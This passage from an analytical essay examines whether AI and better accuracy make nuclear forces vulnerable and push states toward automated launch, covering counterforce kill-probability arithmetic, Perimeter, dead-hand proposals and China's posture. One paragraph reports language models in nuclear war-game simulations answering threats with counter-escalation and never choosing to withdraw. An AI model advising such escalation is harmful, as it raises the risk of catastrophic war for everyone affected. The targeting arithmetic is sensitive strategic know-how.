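| One perfectly reliable warhead, CEP half of LR | 94% | 12 |
| One warhead, 80% reliable | 75% | 50 |
| Two warheads | 94% | 12 |
| Two warheads, 90% of targets correctly located | 84% | 31 |
| Four warheads, 90% of targets correctly located | 90% | 21 |

The last two rows show the limit. If the attacker has the wrong location for 20 of the 200 targets, using four warheads per target instead of two destroys only about ten more, and no number of warheads can bring the survivors below 20. Correctly locating 99 per cent of the targets instead of 90 would do more, leaving about 14 survivors with only two warheads each. In this case, better intelligence, to which AI contributes directly, is worth more than better missiles.

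The formula also assumes that warheads fail independently, but two with the same faulty fuse or the same wrong map may fail together. It leaves out systematic bias as well, which moves the whole pattern of impacts to one side of the target. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) already treated bias as a limit on what an American strike could achieve, along with unreliable missiles and the hardness of the silos.

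### Why a few survivors may be enough

In a nuclear war, even an attack that destroyed 188 of 200 missiles would leave twelve, which could destroy twelve cities, or more if each carried several warheads. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, writes that a few warheads would be enough to "gravely wound" a large nuclear-armed state.

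The average also does not show how unlikely complete success is. With a chance of about 94 per cent against each target, the chance of destroying all 200 is about one in 400,000. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.7 per cent against each. A leader considering such an attack would have to trust figures that nobody could test against a real enemy beforehand.

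This reasoning is strongest in peacetime, when holding back means that no city is destroyed. A leader who believed the enemy was about to launch would compare facing twelve surviving missiles with facing 200, and might think the attack worthwhile. Even so, Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals in several crises and have never carried one out. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, none of which depends on missile accuracy.

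### Lieber and Press's calculation

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, compared the American arsenal of 1985 with that of 2017. According to their shorter account, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, the best American land-based warhead in 1985 had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a submarine-launched one had less than 10 per cent. The modern figures are about 75 and 80 per cent. (Their policy brief for the Belfer Center puts the modern submarine warhead at about 90.)

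They then modelled an attack that used two warheads against each of 200 silos. In 1985 it would have left 42 silos intact. A comparable attack in 2018 could have destroyed them all.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the first result. If two independent warheads each have a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo, both fail 21 per cent of the time, so 42 of 200 silos survive. But the same calculation still leaves about 12 silos at 75 per cent and 8 at 80 per cent. To destroy all 200, the attacker must replace missiles that fail or send more than two warheads at some silos. Lieber and Press argue that the United States can now do both.

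Replacing a missile that fails depends on reprogramming another quickly. The United States equipped its land-based launch centres in the 1990s, and its submarines in the early 2000s, to retarget missiles within minutes. If a rocket fails soon after launch, a crew can assign its target to a missile held in reserve. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans use this method.

Fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next, used to limit how many warheads could usefully be sent at one target. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's blast and radiation. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a cloud of dust covers the target, and even small particles can destroy a warhead flying through it. Only about two warheads can arrive before the cloud covers the target, and the heavier dust takes some 20 minutes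 to settle.

According to Lieber and Press, accuracy has largely removed this problem. If the first warhead destroys the silo, the dust does not matter. If its rocket breaks down on the way, there is no explosion and no dust. The problem arises when a warhead explodes near the silo but not close enough to destroy it. Ludvik reports from the 2017 article that about a quarter of the land-based warheads of 1985 and nearly all the submarine-launched ones would have missed in this way, while none of the modern ones would. Almost all remaining failures would be breakdowns.

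A new fuse also made American submarine warheads better able to destroy silos. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) describe how it works in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*. The older fuse detonated the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path flew past the target before exploding. The new fuse measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air slows it much, and compares the reading with its expected altitude. If the warhead is too high, it will overshoot, so the fuse detonates it in the air above the target. Planners aim slightly beyond the silo so that most errors become overshoots, which the fuse can correct.

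For this 100-kiloton warhead, the lethal radius against the hardest Russian silos roughly equals the CEP, about 100 metres. The formula therefore gives the warhead about a 50 per cent chance of destroying such a silo with the old fuse. The new fuse raises that chance to 86 per cent with no improvement in the missile's aim. To get the same result from guidance alone, engineers would have had to cut the CEP to about 59 metres.

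Kristensen and colleagues counted 136 Russian silos in 2017 and calculated that 272 of these warheads, two per silo, could destroy them. If each warhead had an 86 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about three silos would survive on average. If a fifth of the missiles or warheads also malfunctioned, about 13 would survive.

Very little of this was AI in the present sense. The Navy awarded the contract for the original fuse in the early 1980s, and Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of it as an "early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". Most engineers would now call it rule-based automation, because it compares one measurement with a stored value and adjusts one setting. The better inertial instruments, the star sensors and the retargeting computers also came before modern deep learning. Silos became vulnerable without deep learning, so their history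 is weak evidence for what AI will do next.

### The objections

In a letter replying to Lieber and Press, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted that accurate missiles threaten silos but doubted that this mattered much. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and that both also had submarines and other forces because silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press answered that many other states keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons also threaten. Carr and MacDonald's objection is weaker now than in 2018 because China has since built hundreds of silos.

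Submarines are a harder problem for the theory. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist, objected that nothing in the article showed a serious threat to submarines at sea, which could retaliate after any attack on land. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) likewise found no technically valid case that American submarines were under such a threat. This is a good reason to doubt that Russia or China could disarm the United States, but a weaker reason to doubt that the United States could disarm China, whose submarines are noisier and have to pass through narrow straits.

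Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model excludes factors such as the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the possibility that the other side will detect the attack and launch first. The second omission is very large, because even perfect accuracy achieves nothing against a silo that has already fired its missile. Their calculation is persuasive about what American warheads can do to a silo, but much less so about what an American president could expect from an attack.

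### From detection to damage assessment

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to checking the result. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | The work | Where AI can save time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up something unusual | Screening images and signals |
| Locate and identify | Analysts fix its position and decide what it is | Combining reports from many sources |
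| Track | Sensors follow it until the attack | Predicting its route and redirecting sensors |
| Decide | A commander approves the target and a weapon | Ranking targets and proposing weapons |
| Strike | The weapon travels to the target | Very little, except for changes of route |
| Assess | Analysts judge whether the attack worked | Comparing images from before and after |

Saving time helps against a moving launcher, because the attacker needs many more warheads when the sighting is older. But even if software eliminated the delay before launch, the missile in Li's calculation would still take 14 minutes to arrive, and the attacker would still need about 8 warheads for each launcher. To need fewer, the attacker would have to fire from closer or use a weapon that can follow the launcher.

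As machines shorten the other steps, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so commanders have a growing reason to shorten it too. Damage assessment is harder to speed up. In a disarming attack, the attacker would need to know within minutes which launchers had survived, while smoke and dust covered the targets and decoys burned alongside real vehicles.

### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 show

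The United States used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude as a reasoning layer, both combined intelligence and ranked targets. Anduril's Lattice combined sensor data.

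AI also sped up the delivery of intelligence to aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that information about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds. A similar gain in passing on a launcher's position would matter in a hunt for mobile missiles.

The speed of the attacks did not end the war. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

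The count of Iran's missiles is more relevant to nuclear forces. In November 2026 Ben Ari, on the Israeli news site ynet, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of an American estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock. Some of these may be new, since an Israeli source warned that Iran was rearming, so we cannot tell from the estimate how many survived the bombing. After months of war and intense surveillance, American intelligence was still uncertain by about 1,000 missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that officials found it hard to track both the missiles in storage and those ready to fire.

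A conventional attacker can deal with that uncertainty by striking again the next day, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power cannot wait that long, because the surviving forces may fire within the hour. The 13,000 strikes over 38 days are therefore little evidence of whether the United States could destroy 100 mobile launchers in 20 minutes. They do show that software can process a very long list of targets, which might reasonably worry a state with few weapons.

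Accurate weapons also failed on the first day of the campaign, when an attack on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, but O'Connor summarises media reports that attributed the attack to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If those reports are right, the target was misidentified, and a smaller CEP would have made no difference. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that begin with an unchallenged assumption.

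In Ukraine, AI has helped mainly with guiding drones to their targets. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so developers have built software that keeps a drone on course after the pilot has lost contact. This improves terminal guidance, but it usually works over a short distance and on a target that a person has already selected. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

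### Conventional weapons against nuclear forces

Ukraine's drones have already damaged part of Russia's nuclear bomber force. In May 2025, India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan in what Perry World House calls a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. The bombing shows that a government may be willing to strike a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory, which is different from trying to destroy the neighbour's nuclear weapons.

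Conventional attacks may appeal to a government considering a disarming strike because they kill fewer people and do not break the long tradition against nuclear use. Ludvik found that states which considered preventive attacks on nuclear arsenals in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons, and he thinks modern ones can destroy even silos. He expects that, in the long run, conventional weapons may threaten nuclear forces more than improvements in nuclear accuracy do.

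Lieber and Press go further, writing that conventional weapons can destroy most types of counterforce target. Carr and MacDonald found that claim too broad and unsupported. The formula suggests that it needs careful support because a conventional warhead has a far smaller lethal radius than a nuclear one. If, for illustration, the warhead destroys a launcher within 20 metres, a CEP of 10 metres gives a 94 per cent chance of destroying it, but only if the launcher is still where the attacker thought it was. A launcher moving at 40 km/h travels 20 metres in about two seconds.

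A good seeker changes this calculation more than any other use of AI in guidance. If the weapon can recognise the launcher, the attacker needs to know only which few square kilometres to search. But the weapon also has to be close enough to arrive before the launcher leaves that area. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, and a launcher could travel over 40 kilometres in that time. Drones already circling over the area would reach the launcher sooner, if they survived the air defences.

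Buried facilities are in one respect easier targets than mobile launchers, because they stay where they are, but their important contents may be deep underground or already gone. The United States and Israel both attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and Perry World House judged in November 2026 that their efforts to destroy these sites and force Iran to give up its programme had not so far succeeded.

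### Missile defence against the survivors

An attacker may hope to shoot down whatever its first strike misses. Suppose a defence stops 80 per cent of incoming warheads. Against 200 warheads it would let about 40 through, so it would offer little protection. If a first strike had left only 12 survivors with one warhead each, the defence would let through two or three on average, with about a 7 per cent chance of stopping every one. Combining attack and defence is therefore much more threatening than either alone, although the attacker would still expect to lose cities.

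The main American project is Golden Dome, which Donald Trump announced in January 2025 as protection against missiles from powerful rivals as well as smaller states. Its aims are now narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that it was giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders). The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, relies on technologies such as directed energy.

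The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a layer of interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth and is out of reach of any one launch site most of the time, so a reliable defence needs a great many of them. Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* reports that this layer does not yet exist. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

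DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes Golden Dome's deputy director as saying the command-and-control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", though few details are public. Funding is less certain. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a one-time spending bill, but Senate appropriators criticised this approach and proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's original order, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project in their title, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

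AI could help a defence sort warheads from decoys, track many objects at once and assign interceptors to targets. Officials have not explained how far they intend to rely on it. At a symposium in August 2025, they raised AI-enabled fire control without saying what it would mean in practice (Defense One, 2025). Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described it there as moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The US Army has planned a more gradual start. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), an official said the Army would first define what each human operator does at a fire-control terminal, and then what data a machine would need to do the same work.

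Automatic interception would not break the Lima promise, because firing a non-nuclear interceptor is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. There is also a good case for automating it, since a person who had to approve every shot might run out of time. A defence that made a surprise attack on the leadership in Washington less likely to succeed could even give an American president a reason to wait. But a system that can stop a few dozen North Korean warheads might also stop the few dozen Chinese ones that survived an American first strike, and Chinese planners cannot be sure that the United States would use it only against North Korea.

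## How nuclear states respond when their forces look vulnerable

A government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack can respond in several ways, only one of which is to automate the launch decision. Its choice depends partly on what it fears losing.

An attacker can disarm a country by destroying its weapons or by killing the few people who can order their use. A machine that orders retaliation after the capital is destroyed helps only with the second danger. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, acknowledged this limit in an interview translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy. He said that by the time Russia's backup command system activated, the country could launch only the few missiles that had survived.

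AI that can find missile trucks and submarines makes the nuclear weapons they carry more vulnerable. A state could respond by building a machine that launches its weapons on warning of an attack. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions before launching is safer, but it cannot save launchers that those explosions have already destroyed. A state that automates because of better surveillance therefore has to choose the most dangerous kind of automation over several safer remedies.

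### Seven responses and what they do to the promises

| Response | What it protects | Who decides on use | Does it break the promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and silos | Weapons, by giving the attacker more to hit | The leader, as before | No |
| More mobile launchers, tunnels and decoys | Weapons | The leader, though scattered crews are harder to supervise | No |
| More submarines | Weapons | The leader, who can afford to wait | No |
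| Hardened or mobile command posts | Leaders and their communications | The leader, with a better chance of surviving to decide | No |
| Launch on warning | Weapons in silos | The leader, in minutes and on sensor data | Not the Lima statement; the wider 2022 wording only if people lose control of the warning |
| Authority delegated in advance | The ability to retaliate if the leader dies | A military officer | Probably not, since an officer is also a human |
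| Automatic retaliation | The same ability, and silos too if the machine fires on warning | Nobody at the time of launch | Yes, on any ordinary reading |

The first four responses do not change human control, and they can work well. Building more warheads, for example, means more survive. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of a force, a state with 200 warheads keeps 20, while a state with 600 keeps 60. But the attacker can build more weapons in return, so the gain may not last.

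The phrase "human control" leaves open which human makes the launch decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Under such an arrangement, a commander could start a nuclear war on his own judgement, and a person would still have made the decision.

A government could make a similar argument for automatic retaliation, claiming that its leader made the decision by switching the machine on. That argument would fit the Lima wording poorly, because no person would judge whether the attack was real. It would also conflict with the American law that calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

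Governments' current actions fit the top of the table better than the bottom. Kimball says the United States, China and Russia are modernising and enlarging their forces to close gaps they perceive in deterrence. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge the French arsenal, which Perry World House cites as an example of nuclear states investing in deterrence over cooperation.

### Perimeter

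The Soviet Union came closer to automatic retaliation than any other state is known to have done. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), by Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces, a government commission charged with settling a dispute between missile design bureaus recommended in the late 1960s that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Planners rejected launch on warning because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and because the Soviet Union had no radars abroad, so its leaders would have learned of an attack too late to make a real decision.

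Soviet planners were ready for severe losses. In one document, they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state that expects such losses and still trusts its deterrent will not necessarily panic when an enemy's satellites improve.

But retaliating after an attack requires somebody to give the order. As Podvig reconstructs it, the Soviet procedure went through these stages:

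1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and the top political and military leaders confer. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to.
2. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the leaders are alive, they order a launch or decide against one.
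4. If a reserve command post detects explosions and has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post, it can issue the order itself.
5. Special rockets take off and transmit the order by radio directly to the missile silos.

Perimeter, strictly speaking, is the communication system in the last step. Most people use the name, or "Dead Hand", for the whole arrangement.

Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, helped to make Perimeter work. According to David Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a tunnel in the Urals, testing whether a radio signal could get through the mountain. The next year his superiors gave him the troubled Perimeter project. On 13 November 1984 a rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites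 saw the launch, but it attracted little attention, according to Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009). Hoffman writes that the system entered service in 1985, but Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites the Russian defence ministry for a date of 1986.

Much of the arrangement ran without people. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion, equipment checked the link to the leadership, and the command rockets could launch missiles whose own crews were dead. But the leaders had to send the preliminary command, and a few duty officers in deeply buried concrete spheres might have to decide whether to retaliate. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) puts the number of these officers at three. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom they had to decide.

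In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the document in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). The idea never won enough support, and he concludes that the Soviet system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

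Other accounts make Perimeter sound more automatic. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system that launches its command rockets after a loss of contact, on the assumption that the leadership is dead, and does not mention the officers. Podvig's account deserves more weight because it rests on Soviet documents and the testimony of people who worked on these forces. If he is right, the Soviet leadership had a motive and a specific proposal to remove people from the launch decision but still kept them in it.

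The system may also have made leaders less hasty. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another source said the system was partly meant to restrain Moscow's own hotheads. A leader who is sure his country will retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Delegation and partial automation can both give a leader this assurance, so they are harder to condemn outright than the popular image of a doomsday machine suggests.

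#### What is known of it now

General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Little official information about the system has followed. Ryabikhin mentions what he calls an unconfirmed report that its central component runs on AI software, and no other source here supports that claim.

In September 2026 three news organisations published investigations of a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used military procurement records to show a large construction programme there. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has made a significant upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody ever switched the system off. He sees no sign that the basic principles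 of Russian command have changed.

Russia's visible response to vulnerability was construction work on a bunker, which protects human commanders, but experts disagree about the motive. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar quoted in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian military academic pointed to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of having nuclear weapons.

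Russian policy has moved further toward allowing nuclear use on warning of an attack. The doctrine published in 2020 allowed it if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia probably still prefers to wait for explosions before retaliating.

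### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known public case for automating retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to respond. They meant stealthy cruise missiles, which radar may miss, and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and manoeuvre. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

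Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways the United States could deal with having less time to respond to a nuclear attack. It could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, select one of the responses the president had approved beforehand, and order it. They wrote that they cared less about which option the United States chose than about the loss of response time.

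The proposed system could fire on its own assessment of incoming weapons, even with the president alive and possibly in contact by telephone. This is its most important difference from Perimeter, which is meant to fire only after nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership is dead.

The 2024 article adds safeguards. In peacetime, a new president would work through many attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary about the change. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system accepted any assessment, and if they disagreed, a person would be brought in.

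Requiring several algorithms to agree before accepting an alarm is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If three algorithms each accept one false alarm in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one false alarm in a million. But a false input that they all share, like the American training tape of 1979, could make them all wrong at once, even if they are good and differ in design.

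Lowther and McGiffin say they would avoid giving AI the authority to decide, since the president has already chosen the responses. But in automatic mode, the machine determines that an attack is happening and which scenario it most resembles. A president now has to make those judgements in the few minutes available, and cannot make them years earlier when choosing the responses.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed that new weapons leave leaders much less time to respond, the problem a dead hand is meant to solve. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives more warning than an ordinary intercontinental missile because it is slower over a long flight. A nuclear torpedo cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska, and submarines with cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades.

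O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the information it would receive. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned software that plays the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go program always has the position of every piece, but an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of the sensors once the war began.

O'Brien did not oppose AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage port in Russia and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them immediately would have helped President Kennedy, who would still have decided what to do.

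To prepare for an attack the president might not survive, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, a refuelling system for Air Force One, or a "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction to submarine commanders of the kind British prime ministers write. Michael Horowitz told Field that Washington was unlikely to build a dead hand, which would retaliate automatically, because a country that can always retaliate can accept less warning. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means somebody has already carried out a first one. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not necessarily prevent a first strike either. It would protect the victims only by deterring the attacker, which submarines also do.

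### China

China's nuclear forces look especially vulnerable. According to CSIS figures, few of its missiles would survive an American first strike, and its submarines are fairly noisy. If vulnerability drives states to automate nuclear command and control, China should be among the first to do so.

So far China has mainly built more weapons. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said production had slowed from earlier years, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's independent estimate was at least 600 in January 2025. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives a trajectory of about 1,500 by 2035, a figure the Pentagon first projected in 2022. The estimates of the current stockpile agree well. Any estimate for 2035 depends on how long China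 keeps building, which Chinese leaders themselves may not have decided.

In 2021 American researchers found about 320 missile silos in three large fields in northern and western China, using commercial satellite pictures. According to the Pentagon report, China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. Silos are easy to find, but attacking them uses up warheads. Hitting all 320 with two warheads each would take 640. The expired New START treaty allowed the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and CSIS expects the country to hold about half in reserve against Russia, which would leave about 775. Attacking the silos would take most of those, and many of the silos might be empty.

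Silos are much more useful to a country that can fire its missiles before an attack arrives. The Pentagon calls China's emerging posture "early warning counterstrike", its term for something close to launch on warning. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese infrared satellites can detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then check the warning. By Li's figures, a missile from an American submarine might take 14 minutes to arrive. That would leave Chinese leaders about ten minutes to confer, decide and get the order to the silos.

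China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and its military writers see no conflict between that promise and launch on warning. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science, argued that China could retaliate once it had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, even before the missiles landed. The Lima statement also allows this, provided that a person gives the order. But if the warning is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first, and the people giving the order will have had ten minutes to check whether the attack was real.

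Chinese accounts of the country's nuclear build-up differ. Li Bin and Wu Riqiang stress American efforts to use better surveillance, accurate weapons and missile defence to limit the damage China could inflict. On this view, China is restoring its ability to retaliate. The government's November 2025 white paper describes a policy of self-defence and says China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

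Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a more political explanation in a 2024 study, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*. He argued that Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China's rise and treat it with more restraint, and that this belief has mattered more than any precise calculation of how many warheads would survive. In earlier work cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, Zhao found that the mainstream view in China is that Russia's vague nuclear signals limited Western involvement in Ukraine.

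The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If China is building because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, further American advances in surveillance could push it towards faster and more automatic responses. If it wants political weight, visible missiles provide that, and an automated launch system would add little. Perry World House notes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 showed how unsure outsiders still are about the motive. Fear seems to explain the early-warning satellites better than a desire for status, since few people ever see them. But Wu finds that China lived for decades with a doubtful deterrent, which suggests that fear is not the only motive.

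China is thus moving towards giving people less time to exercise judgement, which is dangerous, but the evidence above contains no plan to remove them from the decision. The fourth step in the pessimistic forecast, from fear to automation, remains the weakest.

### Automation as a threat

A leader might automate nuclear command to frighten an opponent, as well as out of fear. A threat of nuclear war over a limited prize is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer would not take that retaliation into account unless somebody programmed it to. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel.

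Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British respondents in 2023 and 2024, using hypotheses they had registered in advance. All respondents read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read one of two versions of an explicit nuclear threat. In one, Putin would decide whether to carry it out. In the other, an AI system would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

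The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat | Expected risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
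| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points less likely to support defying it | No significant difference |

The second survey was a harder test because it no longer told people that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians read this milder version and gave almost the same probability of nuclear use in both cases, 38.5 and 39.1 per cent. They were still somewhat more willing to back down against the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the other side, or thought surrender to a computer would be easier to explain to voters.

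Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent of the public thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending, so a leader who issued one might win the crisis but later face a better-armed opponent.

Members of the public were randomly assigned a version to read, so the surveys are good evidence that the wording changed their answers. They are much weaker evidence about how a prime minister would react in a crisis, with advisers, secret intelligence and responsibility for the result. Because the surveys measured how the targets of a threat react, they show that a leader might gain something from automation, but not that any leader would accept the risk. They also did not test a dead hand built for retaliation, since Putin's machine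 in the scenario was protecting a conquest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. This was roughly the reverse of how the British politicians responded. But the models' behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline and none without one. Such simulations may show how a model would advise a leader, but not whether the leader would take the advice, and Payne says they need checking against what is known of human reasoning.

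Schwartz and Horowitz describe war-game experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. This suggests that a vulnerable command system can tempt an attacker, but the experiments did not test whether it would tempt the defender to automate.

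### When automation would lower the risk

Suppose a country faces a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disarming attack, and an automatic launch system would cut this to 0.05 per cent by deterring some attackers. The system would reduce the combined risk of attack or accidental launch only if it added less than a 0.05 per cent chance of accidental launch each year, or an average of one in 2,000 years. Adding 0.01 per cent would bring the combined risk down to 0.06 per cent, while adding 0.2 per cent would raise it to 0.25 per cent.

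These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the test still shows how reliable the machine would have to be. Podvig describes three false warnings of missile attack on Soviet systems between January 1978 and September 1983, or about one every two years. In the first, a commander ran a training program without telling his superiors. In the others, a computer treated a test trajectory as real, and satellite software misread difficult lighting. A machine that fired on warning and faced one such alarm every two years would have to reject at least 999 in every 1,000 to stay under the limit. Perimeter would have passed this test more easily, since none of the three alarms involved a nuclear explosion.

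A rival's response can also cancel the benefit. Suppose each of two countries has a machine that halves the risk of attack in this way but adds a 0.03 per cent risk of accidental launch. The first country to automate reduces its own risk from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent. Once its rival also automates, the first country faces accidents from both machines, and its risk rises to 0.11 per cent, slightly higher than if neither had automated.

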